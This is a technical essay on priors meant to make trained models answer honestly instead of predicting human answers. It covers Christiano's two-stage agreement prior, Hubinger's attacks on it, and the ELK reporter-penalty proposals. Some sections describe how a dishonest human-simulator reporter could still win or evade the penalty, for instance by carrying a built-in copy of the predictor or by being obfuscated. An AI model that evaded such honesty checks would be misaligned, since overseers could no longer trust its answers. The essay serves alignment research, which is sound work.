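The repetition may be harmless, because by the chain rule the translation rules add only the bits that the world model doesn't already supply. Evan Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, finds it very plausible that this closes the gap, but he describes two cases in which it might not. If the world model represents people neuron by neuron, there may be no easy way to extract the meanings of words from it. If it represents people's reasoning at a higher level, it will include their mistakes, and the simplest way to extract a translation may copy those too. The result would then answer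 questions just as the instrumental model does.

Hubinger, who worked on the idea with Christiano, assumes from that point on that the gap exists. Christiano likewise assumes the gap's size in his figures.

### Drawing the second group again

Christiano's prior generates a model with two heads, which are answer procedures that share the rest of the network. One head answers by translating from the world model, and the other by predicting what a person would say.

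1. Draw the first group of parameters. In the case Christiano hopes for, it contains both heads and part of the world model, but no facts about how people answer questions.
2. Draw the second group, which fills in the rest of the world model, including the people.
3. Run both heads on a set of training questions. If any of their answers differ, throw away the second group, keep the first and return to step 2.
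4. Stop when the heads agree on every question.

The training data then update this prior by Bayes' rule, as they would any other.

Christiano supposes that the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion, the intended head 10,000 bits and the instrumental head 1,000.

| Model | World model | Heads | Discount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental head, ordinary prior | N | 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
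| Intended head, ordinary prior | N | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Both heads, ordinary prior | N | 11,000 | 0 | N + 11,000 |
| Both heads, two-stage prior | N | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

The discount depends on the pass rate, the share of second-stage draws that make the heads agree. The instrumental head outputs whatever the people in the world model would answer. If a random draw produces those people, they will use words in many different ways, and their answers will almost never match the intended head's on every question in a large set.

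To quantify "almost never", Christiano compares two ways of picking a use of language at random. One is to draw a translator from the simplicity prior, which gives a 10,000-bit translator a probability of $2^{-10{,}000}$. The other is to draw a random world and see how its people answer questions. If both are equally likely to produce correct usage, the pass rate is also $2^{-10{,}000}$, and the discount is 10,000 bits.

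The discount depends on how often a random person's answers are correct, so it isn't the 9,000-bit difference between the two heads. The instrumental head's 1,000 bits are the length of an instruction for looking up a person's answer, which is unrelated to how often such answers are correct.

A model with two instrumental heads stays at N + 1,000 bits. The second head can be a copy of the first, which adds hardly any bits, and the copies agree no matter which people the world model contains. The pass rate is therefore 1 and the discount is zero. By these figures, a model that contains the intended head has made up a deficit of 9,000 bits.

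### The rule for the new probabilities

Let a be the first-stage draw, b the second-stage draw and G the condition. The pass rate for a is r = p(G | a), the total probability, given a, of every b that meets the condition.

The loop can stop at a particular passing b on the first attempt, with probability p(b | a). It can also fail once and then stop there, with probability (1 − r) p(b | a), or fail twice and then stop there, and so on. Adding these up gives

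$$p(b \mid a)\left[1 + (1-r) + (1-r)^2 + \ldots\right] = \frac{p(b \mid a)}{r}.$$

Multiplying by the probability of drawing a in the first place gives the new probability of the pair:

$$p_G(a,b) = \frac{p(a,b)}{p(G \mid a)}.$$

In bits, the pair's length falls by −log₂ p(G | a), which is the discount.

Ordinary conditioning would return to step 1 after a failure and draw a again as well. The result is p(a,b)/p(G), where p(G) is the overall probability of meeting the condition. Every surviving pair has the same p(G) in its denominator, so if one survivor was a thousand times as probable as another beforehand, it still is afterwards. Under the two-stage prior, each pair has its own denominator. A pair (a,b) gains on a rival (a′,b′) by the factor

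$$\frac{p(G \mid a')}{p(G \mid a)}.$$

Ordinary conditioning makes a first stage less probable the more often it fails. If a first stage *a* passes only one time in a thousand, most runs that begin with *a* have to start over and end with a different first stage. In the two-stage prior, every run that begins with *a* also ends with *a*, so a first stage that rarely passes is as common at the end as at the beginning.

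For any a with a pass rate above zero, the new probabilities of its pairs add up to p(a), just as the old ones did. The total over all pairs therefore can't exceed 1, so by the Kraft inequality a code with the new lengths exists, up to rounding. The probability b gains comes from other second stages that failed with the same a.

The count also includes the length of the condition. The requirement that the heads agree belongs to the prior and applies to every model. It is hard to satisfy only for a model whose heads differ, and the first stage contains the full description of both heads. Unlike the relabelled cubic in the third section, a two-headed model leaves out nothing a reader would need. A reader can reconstruct it from the prior and the discounted description, although decoding may take an impossible amount of computation.

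The rule also sets a lower limit on length. For a passing pair, p(a,b) can't exceed p(a) p(G | a), so $p_G(a,b)$ can't exceed p(a). A discount can therefore remove at most the length that the second stage adds.

### A ten-bit example

Suppose the second stage is a string of ten random bits, so each of the 1,024 possible strings has probability $2^{-10}$. Only one, b\*, fits the data. The intended first stage takes 11 bits and passes only b\*, while a rival first stage takes 1 bit and passes every string.

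| Prior | Intended first stage with b\* | Rival first stage with b\* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $2^{-21}$ | $2^{-11}$ |
| Conditioned on G in the ordinary way | $2^{-21}/p(G)$ | $2^{-11}/p(G)$ |
| Two-stage | $2^{-11}$ | $2^{-11}$ |

The tie is easier to see by counting runs. Out of 2,097,152 runs, we expect about half, 1,048,576, to begin with the rival. Each of these keeps the first string it draws, which is b\* in about 1,024 of them. We expect another 1,024 runs to begin with the intended first stage. If each of these drew only once, about one would get b\*. Under the two-stage prior, each redraws until it gets b\*, which takes 1,024 attempts on average. Once the data rule out every other string, each hypothesis has about 1,024 runs left.

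The intended first stage can pick out one string in 1,024 because it contains ten bits of information about that string. The ordinary prior counts those ten bits twice, in a and again in b\*, while the two-stage prior counts them once. The rival's description repeats no information, so the two-stage prior doesn't reduce its bit count.

A less exact condition gives a smaller discount. If the 11-bit first stage passed four strings instead of one, its pass rate would be 1/256 and its discount 8 bits. The total would then be 13 bits, and the rival would be four times as probable.

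The tie also depends on how many bits it takes to specify b\*, which is about ten for a typical ten-bit string. But if b\* were ten zeros, a first stage might describe the condition in three or four bits and still gain the full ten bits from conditioning on it. It would then beat the rival, because the uniform second-stage prior gives a simple string too little probability. A model that uses the instrumental head could gain in the same way if its own condition had a short enough description.

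### Finding the second-simplest solution

A small procedure based on discounts shows what the agreement condition can do when the second stage is less flexible than a whole model of humanity. Suppose an analyst is looking for a program made of two parts, x and b, that passes a set of tests. A simplicity prior will usually lead to the simplest x that works. The analyst would also like the second-simplest x, in case it behaves better on inputs outside the tests.

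The first stage therefore draws two candidates, x and x′, and the second stage draws one b for both to use. The analyst conditions on the two resulting programs giving the same outputs on every test, then keeps only results in which at least one program passes the tests.

Suppose b is a random 12-bit string, the simplest solution takes 5 bits, and the second-simplest takes 9. Both solutions pass the tests if b has the right value and fail in different ways otherwise.

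| Candidates | First stage | b | Discount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simplest solution twice | 5 | 12 | 0 | 17 |
| The simplest and the second-simplest | 14 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| The second-simplest solution twice | 9 | 12 | 0 | 21 |

The table leaves out the bit or so it takes to request a copy. The mixed pair has a 3-bit advantage, so it is eight times as probable as two copies of the simplest solution. In general, it is more probable than those copies if the discount is larger than the length of the second-simplest solution. Here the discount is 12 bits and that length is 9. The analyst ends up with both solutions but doesn't know which is which.

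Encoding one solution in two ways gains nothing from the condition, because the condition compares outputs rather than descriptions. Suppose a 7-bit x′ is just another way of writing the simplest x. The two agree for every b, so conditioning on their agreement saves no bits, and the pair takes 24 bits.

For image recognition, the procedure would look for the second-simplest way to recognise a dog. If a network's simplest method relied on collars and leads, the second might rely on the shape of the animal. The example depends on the same assumption as the table, that the two methods rarely agree unless the shared part of the network is right.

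### Does the scheme only square the prior?

A commenter under Hubinger's post doubted that the condition could achieve anything, because if the heads have to give identical outputs, the prior seems equivalent to drawing one head and copying it. Hubinger agreed that conditioning in a single step would do nothing, but said the scheme requires two steps. The first step has to describe the condition, but satisfying it takes no extra bits.

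The commenter then worked through the equations and made the objection more precise. Many parameter settings compute the same function, so let P(f) be the total probability of all the settings that compute f. If we draw two heads independently, and redraw both until they compute the same function, the probability that this function is f is proportional to P(f)², because both heads have to compute f.

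Squaring doubles every difference in bits, so the instrumental head's lead over the intended head in Christiano's figures would grow from 9,000 bits to 18,000. On this reading, the scheme would make the original problem worse.

The calculation is correct if the first stage contains the world model and the second contains the heads, and Hubinger accepted it for that arrangement. But he had a different one in mind, in which the first stage contains both heads and everything in the world model except the people, and the second stage adds a model of humans. The heads are then drawn only once, so their probabilities aren't squared.

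The heads in Hubinger's arrangement also remain different functions. One might look up Alice's location in the world model, while the other looks up how a person would answer a question about it. The two will usually give different answers to "Is Alice on the train?" if the gap is filled with a random model of humans, but they will agree if the model is accurate and the person can tell where Alice is.

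This led the commenter to ask whether the system could ever tell people something they didn't know. Someone who speaks no German can't translate a German phrase, so the commenter wondered if the system would have to reply "I don't know". Hubinger answered that the heads have to agree only where people get the answer right, and can differ everywhere else. Christiano's version ensures this through the choice of training questions. In a version that applies the condition to all possible inputs, the model has to include a check of whether a person would understand the question.

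By the end of the exchange, the disagreement had narrowed to one quantity. Let L stand for description length, W for the complete world model, and f₊ and f₋ for the intended and instrumental heads. Using Hubinger's accounting for the version with a check, the two-headed model takes about

$$L(W) + L(f_-) + L(f_+) + L(\text{check}) - L_{\min}$$

bits, where $L_{\min}$ is the length of the simplest model of humans that meets the condition. The instrumental model takes L(W) + L(f₋). The two are level if $L_{\min}$ equals the length of the intended head plus that of the check. The commenter accepted the formula but saw no intuitive reason why the saving should be that large, and was content to leave the question open.

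The formula may also overstate the saving, because $L_{\min}$ counts only the simplest human model that meets the condition, while the true pass rate adds up the probabilities of all of them. This is the same choice between the shortest encoding and the sum as in the previous section, but here the extra encodings reduce the gain. Suppose the simplest passing model of humans takes 10,000 bits, and another $2^{1500}$ models of 11,000 bits also pass. Together, the longer models have a probability of $2^{-9500}$, so the discount is about 9,500 bits instead of 10,000. Hubinger reports Christiano's conjecture that the approximation is never off by more than a constant factor, and notes that they have neither a proof nor an estimate of the factor.

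### How a network might divide its parameters

Hubinger's reply depends on what the designer and the prior put in each stage. A neural network's parameters aren't labelled "head" or "model of humans", so training might not produce the division he wants.

Christiano's version for networks measures complexity by how far the parameters move. The first stage moves them from their starting values θ₀ to θ₁, and the second stage moves them on to θ₂. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the probability after training is

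$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_2) - |\theta_1-\theta_0|^2 - |\theta_2-\theta_1|^2 - \lambda C(\theta_2) - \log\int e^{-|\theta-\theta_1|^2-\lambda C(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

The first term is the log-probability of the training answers, and the two squared distances are the usual penalties for complexity. C is the average disagreement between the heads. The large number λ replaces a requirement of exact agreement with a steep penalty for disagreement, which suits training methods that improve a network in small steps.

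The integral is a smooth version of the pass rate. If few of the settings near θ₁ make the heads agree, the integral is small and the bonus, which is minus its logarithm, is large. Calculating the bonus exactly would require searching the second-stage settings again for every candidate θ₁. Christiano was fairly optimistic about finding a faster approximation.

The squared distances create a difficulty that Hubinger calls bit-splitting. Suppose a parameter has to move from 0 to 1. If one stage makes the whole move, the penalty is 1. If each stage moves it halfway, the penalty is ¼ + ¼ = ½. The prior therefore favours spreading every change evenly over the two stages, including changes that describe people. The first stage would then already contain a rough model of humans, but the argument needs it to have none.

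A penalty on the plain distance removes this incentive, since ½ + ½ is still 1, so bit-splitting depends on the details of the prior. Hubinger doesn't think such a penalty describes real networks well either. He suggests looking for networks in which either group of parameters can grow as large as necessary, with a penalty proportional to its size. He had no satisfactory solution when he wrote.

### Why the scheme can at best level the field

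In the example with the second-simplest solution, the mixed pair overtook its rival. Christiano expected the intended model to tie at best, because his second stage can produce agreement in other ways. The second stage could turn the instrumental head into a copy of the intended one. If the designer prevented that, it could still build the intended head into the world model, for instance as the way people in that model decide what to say.

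Writing out the intended head takes 10,000 bits, so random draws produce it with a probability of about $2^{-10{,}000}$. The pass rate is therefore at least that high, and the discount is at most 10,000 bits. Since the heads take 11,000 bits, the two-headed model still needs at least N + 1,000 bits after the discount.

The instrumental model may well stay ahead even after the discount. When Christiano estimated the pass rate, he assumed that a random world is no more likely to produce correct language than a random translator is. If random worlds are more likely to produce it, more of them pass and the discount shrinks. With a pass rate of $2^{-6000}$, for example, the two-headed model would take N + 5,000 bits, and the instrumental model would still be favored by a factor of $2^{4000}$.

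An extreme case shows how that could happen. Suppose a world model consisted of the laws of physics and followed events from the Big Bang until talking creatures evolved. Those creatures would have reason to develop words for the objects and other creatures around them. Their way of answering questions might match the intended head far more often than a translator assembled from random bits would. Christiano thought such cases would be harmless when combined with iterated amplification, a method in which people answer hard questions with the help of AI systems, but he didn't develop the argument there.

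The number of training questions also limits the discount. A hypothesis can pass n yes-or-no questions by giving the people in its world model a list of the n required answers. A random draw contains that list with probability at least $2^{-n}$, up to a constant factor for the routine that reads it. A thousand questions can therefore give a discount of at most slightly more than 1,000 bits, and the full 10,000 bits require at least about 10,000 questions. The questions must also be varied enough that a crude model of humans won't get them all right.

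Errors in the answers cause two problems. If the intended head correctly answers a question that real people would get wrong, an accurate model of humans makes the heads disagree, and a strict agreement condition would then reject the world model the designer wants. The errors also count against the intended model when the data update the prior. If the intended model gives each mistaken label a probability of one in a thousand while the instrumental model predicts it with near certainty, each mistake favors the instrumental model by about 10 bits. If the two models started out tied, a hundred such mistakes would put the instrumental model about 1,000 bits ahead.

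Christiano had no complete remedy for this. He suggested asking people to compare pairs of answers and using only the comparisons they are sure about. A mistake would then matter only if people confidently judged a good answer from the intended model to be worse. He also pointed out that mistakes are harmless if the model cannot predict them.

### Simple and complex labels

Even with a perfect tie, nothing in the training process favors the intended head's answers. Christiano's second step is meant to break the tie by producing labels in two ways. In the simple process, a person just answers the question. In the complex process, people consult more evidence, such as extra camera footage and other witnesses' answers, possibly with help from AI systems.

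A small dataset contains only questions that the simple process answers correctly. A larger one contains those questions plus perhaps a tenth as many on which the complex process has revealed a mistake by the simple one. The heads must agree on the small dataset, and the first head must answer correctly on the large one.

Each head could now answer as intended, predict the simple process or predict the complex process. Christiano assigns these 10,000, 1,000 and 2,000 bits.

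| First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Simple | N + 1,000 |
| Intended | Complex | N + 2,000 |
| Intended | Intended | N + 10,000 |
| Complex | Simple | Above N + 1,000 if the discount is below 1,000 |
| Complex | Complex | N + 2,000 |
| Complex | Intended | N + 2,000 |
| Simple | Any of the three | Doesn't fit the large dataset |

The best pairing has the intended head first, as Christiano hoped. It is 1,000 bits ahead of two copies of the complex head, so the prior gives it $2^{1000}$ times as much weight.

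That lead is the difference in length between the complex and simple heads. If predicting the complex process took 1,200 bits instead of 2,000, the lead would fall to 200 bits, and if both processes were equally hard to predict, there would be no lead. Pairing a complex head with a simple one is a further risk. The two heads together take at least 2,000 bits, so the pair stays behind only if they agree often enough in random worlds to keep its discount below 1,000 bits. Christiano thought this plausible because the two processes usually give the same answer for the same reasons.

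He expected the complex process to be harder to predict mainly because it can include AI systems as large as the one in training. A system can't easily contain a full simulation of something its own size, so it would have to predict the outcome by less direct methods, and describing those might take more bits. He worried most that predicting the simple process efficiently might need methods just as complicated.

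## Which other conditions earn the same discount more cheaply?

Christiano's prior draws the first group of parameters once and redraws the second group until the two heads agree. This procedure gives a discount for any condition that few draws meet, and agreement between heads is one such condition. An instrumental model could also get a discount by using a condition that takes fewer bits to describe than a translator does.

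### One output and one check

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger replaces the two heads with one output, the model's answer to a question, and one check, which is either true or false. The prior redraws the second group of parameters until the check is true on every input.

This is the same prior in a different form, because any check can become a second head that copies the first head's output when the check passes and gives a different answer when it fails. The two heads then agree exactly when the check passes.

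The first stage contains the description of the check, so a model can use any condition whose description it includes. Suppose a check adds c bits to the first stage and has a pass rate of r. It shortens the model's total whenever

$$c < -\log_2 r,$$

that is, whenever it costs fewer bits than its discount. A check that is always true costs almost nothing and has no discount, and a model that uses it is just the ordinary instrumental model. The intended model's check compares the translator's answer with the person's answer. It costs about 10,000 bits because it contains the translator, and Christiano hoped for a discount of the same size.

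In the ten-bit example from the previous section, the intended first stage takes 11 bits and passes only the string b\*, while the rival takes 1 bit and passes every string. Now suppose one string in 16, including b\*, meets some condition that takes 2 bits to describe.

| First stage | Its length | Bits for b\* | Discount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Rival with the 2-bit check | 3 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
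| Intended | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Intended with the 2-bit check | 13 | 10 | 10 | 13 |

The 2-bit check raises the rival's probability from $2^{-11}$ to $2^{-9}$, four times that of the intended model. Adding the same check to the intended model lowers its probability to $2^{-13}$, because the check adds 2 bits without excluding any more strings. The model's own condition already excludes every string except b\*.

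The result would be different if the two conditions restricted different parts of the second stage, because the short check breaks the tie only if its discount overlaps with the intended model's. Suppose the second stage has 14 random bits, the intended model's condition fixes ten of them, and the short check fixes the other four. Both models then take 15 bits without the short check and 13 with it.

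Few strings can pass a check that saves this many bits overall. In the example, there are at most four 2-bit descriptions and each check passes 64 of the 1,024 strings, so at most a quarter of the strings can gain a net 2 bits this way. More generally, the Kraft inequality implies that a random second-stage draw has a probability of at most $2^{-k}$ of passing at least one check whose discount exceeds the length of its description by k bits or more.

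The rival can therefore gain thousands of bits only if the correct second stage is extremely unusual among random draws. An accurate world model is that unusual because it contains no contradictions and predicts real observations. Both properties take few words to state.

Hubinger looks for such checks by setting up a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender proposes a prior and describes the intended model under it. The attacker then tries to find an unintended model that fits the data with a shorter total length. Several of the attacks use a simpler check, while others exploit how the parameters divide into stages or how the world model represents people.

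### Splitting a change between the stages

The defender assumes that it takes a negligible number of bits to put the model of people in the second stage and everything else in the first. Bit-splitting, as in the previous section's example of one change shared between two stages, makes this doubtful.

The effect grows with the number of parameters that share the change. Suppose a network's output depends on the sum of 100 weights, and this sum has to rise by 1.

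| Change | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One weight moves by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 100 weights move by 0.01 | 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 | 100 × 0.01 = 1 |

The squared penalty is a hundred times smaller for the spread-out change. It therefore favours putting part of the model of people in the first stage, which the prior never redraws. Every second-stage draw then starts with a partly correct model of people, so more draws pass and the discount shrinks.

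The absolute penalty is the same in both rows, so it doesn't push training toward the division that the argument depends on. Hubinger doesn't expect the growing networks he suggests as a fix to be very hard to build, but he still considers bit-splitting unsolved.

### Consistent world models

In Hubinger's setting, a world model supplies axioms, and the rest of the model deduces statements from them. Many random sets of axioms would be inconsistent, so an attacker can move the whole world model to the second stage and add a check that the deduced statements are consistent.

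Write D(G) for the discount from a condition G, and L for description length as before. W is the world model, and f₊ and f₋ are the intended and instrumental heads. The instrumental model with a consistency check then takes

$$L(W) + L(f_-) + L(\text{consistency}) - D(\text{consistency})$$

bits. Without the check, it takes L(W) + L(f₋). The check is worthwhile if describing it takes fewer bits than it saves, which seems likely.

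The defender can reply by giving the intended model the same check. Its whole world model then moves to the second stage too, and its total becomes

$$L(W) + L(f_-) + L(f_+) + L(\text{consistency}) - D(\text{consistency and agreement}).$$

Subtracting the instrumental model's total shows what a tie now requires:

$$D(\text{consistency and agreement}) - D(\text{consistency}) = L(f_+).$$

The left side equals −log₂ of the share of consistent worlds in which the heads agree. Christiano estimated how often they agree in random worlds, consistent or not. If consistency already restricts how people use language, the heads will agree more often in consistent worlds, so agreement will save fewer bits.

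Suppose the consistency check takes 500 bits and saves 50,000, and agreement saves 10,000 bits among all worlds but only 6,000 among consistent ones. The head lengths are Christiano's, and N is the length of the world model.

| Model | Before the discount | Discount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental head, no check | N + 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
| Both heads, agreement | N + 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
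| Instrumental head, consistency | N + 1,500 | 50,000 | N − 48,500 |
| Both heads, consistency and agreement | N + 11,500 | 56,000 | N − 44,500 |

The consistency check breaks the tie and gives the instrumental model a 4,000-bit advantage. Hubinger calls this the composition problem, because the intended model's discount must still be large enough when every other worthwhile check is added.

The translator is at a disadvantage here because it belongs to the first stage, before inconsistent worlds are excluded. Hubinger's possible fix is a prior with many rounds of conditioning. An early round would restrict world models to consistent ones, a later round would draw the translator, and agreement would come after that. If consistency makes language easier to specify, the translator should then become shorter as well.

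He hadn't fully worked out this prior. It would reduce the composition problem to a comparison in which every term benefits from consistency, but even then he wasn't sure that the discount would be large enough to offset the translator. The procedure also depends on suitable parameters existing for later rounds, and that may be extremely difficult to test in machine learning.

### A check that can refer to the data

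Christiano's original prior runs the check on the training set, which gives the attacker a much more powerful condition. Suppose every input is a video, and a good world model could predict the second half of each video from the first. The attacker's check is true only if the world model predicts the second half of every video with certainty.

This check takes few bits to describe because the description refers to the videos without containing them. Yet almost no random world model passes it, and any that does must contain much of what the videos show about the world, probably including how people talk.

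Suppose the check takes 2,000 bits and leaves only 1,000 of the world model's trillion bits to specify. With a 1,000-bit instrumental head, the total is 4,000 bits. If the intended model uses the same check, its first stage alone takes 13,000 bits (11,000 for the heads and 2,000 for the check). No discount can bring a total below the length of the first stage, so the intended model is still at least 9,000 bits longer.

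The discount can be this large because video contains so much information. A world model could always pass by storing the second halves of the videos, so the discount can't be much larger than the number of bits in those halves. Each yes-or-no answer in the previous section allowed a discount of at most about one bit, but 35 hours of video at 8 megabits a second contain about a trillion bits.

Hubinger calls this the dataset conditioning problem and thinks it is probably the most fatal problem for the original proposal. The inputs affect the prior before the answers update it, so a condition that refers to "these inputs" can use their content without that content counting toward its complexity. He proposes to fix this by running the check on all possible inputs, so that the prior no longer depends on the data set.

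Nobody can test every input, so he suggests training two networks against each other, as in a generative adversarial network. One network would search for inputs on which the other's check is false.

No world model can predict the second half of every conceivable video, so the attacker now needs a way to identify the real ones. The check becomes "either this input isn't real, or the world model predicts its second half". Hubinger argues that recognising real inputs requires almost as much knowledge as predicting the world. If so, the test for real inputs could take as many bits as the world model it was supposed to save.

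### Signed documents

Some real inputs, such as digitally signed documents, are much easier to recognise. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. If the data set contains signed documents, the attacker can use the check "either this input has no valid signature from this key, or the world model predicts its second part from its first". A verification routine is short, and a modern public key can be as small as 256 bits.

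The discount depends on the adversary that searches for failures.

| Adversary | Signed inputs it can test | Effect on the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited ability to forge signatures | Any string, including nonsense | None, because signatures no longer mark real documents |
| Has the data set but can't forge | The real signed documents | Large, because the world model must predict the people who wrote them |
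| Can't forge and has no data set | None | None, because the check never fails |

Only the second adversary gives the attacker an advantage. The documents contain human language, so predicting them overlaps with the agreement condition, which brings back the composition problem.

Hubinger's fix is to hide the data set from the adversary. This works in theory but could make the prior almost impossible to implement, because someone would have to train a network to find useful test cases without letting it see any real ones.

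### Questions that people should understand

Running the check on all inputs makes the attacker's condition longer to describe, but the intended model then needs an exemption for questions that people wouldn't understand (see the previous section). The discount must be at least as large as the combined length of the exemption and the translator.

The simplest definition of understanding, that a person understands a question if their answer matches the translator's, gives no discount. Under this definition, the check is true whether or not the heads agree, so every second-stage draw passes.

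A useful definition has to specify which questions a person should understand, whether or not the person in a particular draw understands them. Hubinger found no definition that was both satisfactory and simple, although he thought one should exist. Of the remaining problems, he thought this was the most likely to disappear without a change to the prior.

By the limit in the previous section, the discount can't exceed about 10,000 bits, which covers the translator but not the exemption. If the exemption takes even 300 bits to define, the intended model is at least 300 bits behind the instrumental one.

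Open-ended questions cause a separate difficulty. A commenter under Hubinger's post points out that a question such as how to design a chair has many honest answers. To agree with a person, the translator would have to choose the same answer they would, which seems to require predicting the person.

Christiano replied that the condition should be weaker than exact agreement. The instrumental head could judge whether the intended head's answer looks plausible, and training could penalise only answers that are much worse than an alternative. This would help with open questions, but it would reduce the discount because more random worlds would meet the weaker condition. Christiano added that other problems would very likely make the whole family of approaches fail before this one mattered.

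### People who avoid difficult situations

The intended model can also have the right first stage but an unintended model of people. If the check covers all inputs, the heads have to agree even in strange situations that never appear in the data. An accurate model of people has to produce the right answers in those situations, but a model in which people never get into them does not.

Hubinger's example is a person who lives for a million years. Predicting what such a person would say could be very complicated, but a rule that people never choose to live that long is easy to describe. If the accurate description takes another 3,000 bits and the rule takes 20, the rule makes the world model 2,980 bits shorter. No training example contradicts the rule, since nobody in the data is a million years old.

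The translator's output would still accurately describe the world model, but the world model would be wrong about which events can happen, and no honest translation can correct that. Hubinger calls this the event-avoidance problem and expects it to affect Christiano's original version too, though less severely.

To fix this, Christiano suggested changing how training adjusts the network. When training pushes the heads to agree, it would hold the intended head's answers fixed. It could then improve the model of people, but it couldn't gain by simplifying the world until every question had a simple answer. He was uneasy about this change, partly because he saw no equivalent for a search over programs.

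Hubinger found an equivalent that keeps an old copy of the second-stage parameters alongside the new one and uses the old copy wherever the training rule would hold an answer fixed. He calculated that this improves the intended model's position against event avoidance by a factor of two. He suspected that repeating the procedure would make the factor as large as necessary, but he hadn't done the analysis.

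One step of the procedure draws a model uniformly from all possible models. He thinks this is probably impossible for a neural network, because random weights produce simple functions more often than complex ones. He hoped Christiano's training rule would have the same effect as the procedure, but had no strong argument for that.

### Rocks for brains

The most damaging problem for the version that checks all inputs comes from the exemption for questions that people don't understand. A random second-stage draw might contain a person who understands nothing. The exemption then covers every question, so the check is always true. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem.

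The prior determines the pass rate before the training data update anything, so every draw that meets the condition counts towards it. That includes worlds with such people, even though the data later rule those worlds out for giving bad answers to questions about human behaviour.

Suppose a person who understands nothing takes 50 bits to describe. The pass rate is then at least $2^{-50}$, so the discount can't exceed 50 bits. If the exemption takes 2,000 bits, the intended model's total is at least

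$$N + 11{,}000 + 2{,}000 - 50 = N + 12{,}950.$$

The plain instrumental model takes N + 1,000 bits, almost 12,000 fewer than the intended model. An easy way to satisfy the intended model's condition removes nearly all of that model's discount, so the instrumental model is shorter even without a clever check.

A variant of the attack also fits the data. Its world model describes people in enough detail to support correct answers about human behaviour, but these people understand no questions on any other subject. Leaving out their general beliefs saves bits, and the difference doesn't show in the data because of the exemption.

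Hubinger's most promising repair is to define the exemption without mentioning the model of people. The heads might have to agree on all questions about basic facts of the world, and could differ on everything else. A person with a rock for a brain would then fail the check. He thought such a definition might not be very hard to find, but earlier in the same post he expected an exemption that didn't depend on the model of people to be quite large, which would add too much complexity. So the repair works only if a short definition covers enough questions that people reliably answer correctly.

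A designer therefore has to choose between two flawed versions of the check. If the check uses the data set, an attacker can refer to a trillion bits of real observations while adding almost no complexity. If it uses all possible inputs, that reference adds much more complexity, but the intended model needs a description of the questions that people should understand. Hubinger considered both problems essentially fatal to their respective versions, and called the first dataset conditioning and the second rocks for brains.

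### Reporters that work with many predictors

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) approach the same problem differently in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor, which contains the world model, forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and a reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter can be an intended head, which they call a direct translator, or an instrumental head, which they call a human simulator.

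They no longer assume that the reporter gets its model of people from the predictor. A reporter could contain its own model of people and still be shorter than a translator. A prior that only prevented the reporter from reusing the predictor's model would therefore not rule out such a reporter.

One proposal in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* penalises a reporter for working with many different predictors. A translator depends on the details of a particular predictor. For example, it might compare the predictor's 38th variable with its 187th to find out whether the diamond is in the room. In another predictor, those variables would mean something else, and the translator would produce nonsense. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way.

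The proposed penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter works. To estimate it, training would search for the simplest alternative predictor for which the reporter's answers still look plausible to a human. In terms of description length, this gives approximately

$$L(\text{reporter}) + L(\text{predictor}) - L(\text{simplest compatible predictor}).$$

This has the same form as the two-stage prior. The reporter is the first stage, the predictor is the second, and compatibility is the condition. As in Hubinger's formula, the simplest passing candidate substitutes for the full pass rate.

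Event avoidance can also occur in the search. A predictor that is certain nothing interesting will happen can work with almost any reporter, because the reporter never has to answer a difficult question. Christiano and colleagues therefore think the test must also examine conditional probabilities, such as how likely an object is to be in a particular place later if it is in a given place now.

Their counterexample is a reporter with a built-in copy of the predictor's description. It answers like a human simulator if the predictor it receives matches this copy, and nonsensically otherwise. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, so it avoids the penalty completely, even though it never translates anything.

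The copy takes as many bits as the predictor's description, so the trick matters most when that description is short. A predictor with a short description can still perform an enormous computation, for example by applying a few physical laws to a vast number of atoms. Suppose the laws take 5,000 bits to describe, a human simulator 50,000 and a translator 200,000.

| Reporter | Reporter's length | Predictor's length | Largest possible discount | Smallest possible total |
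|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator with a copy of the predictor | 55,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 55,000 |
| Translator | 200,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 200,000 |

The copy adds as many bits as it saves, so the human simulator would take 55,000 bits with or without it. The translator's discount can't close the gap, because it can't exceed the predictor's 5,000 bits.

The report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three short rules. People in its example observe only rough counts of living cells and recognise objects by how they move. A translator must store every object's exact cell pattern, so its length grows with the size of the patterns. A human simulator needs only the people's rules about how objects behave, and the length of those rules grows more slowly.

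A trillion-bit predictor would allow a far larger discount. Christiano and colleagues think the penalty has significant promise when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they believe is the usual case. Their counterexample shows that the penalty can fail, but not that it fails for the kinds of predictors people train.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. According to its *ELK prize results*, two entrants suggested penalising reporters that are easy to adapt to many predictors, even if they work with only one now. A human simulator with a built-in copy would normally be easy to adapt by deleting the comparison.

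Obfuscation defeats this version. An obfuscated program behaves like the original, but its code is so scrambled that nobody can usefully modify it. Adapting an obfuscated human simulator could then be as hard as learning a new one from scratch. Obfuscation makes the simulator longer, but if it was much shorter than a translator to begin with, it will still be shorter afterward.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a way to shorten the reporter itself, which their appendix presents as a generalisation of Christiano's proposal in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Suppose the predictor represents everything as quarks. The reporter would describe a family of possible definitions of a diamond in those terms, rather than contain one full definition. Training would then search the family for a definition that fits a few known facts, such as that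 diamonds are rare, hard and found in the earth's mantle.

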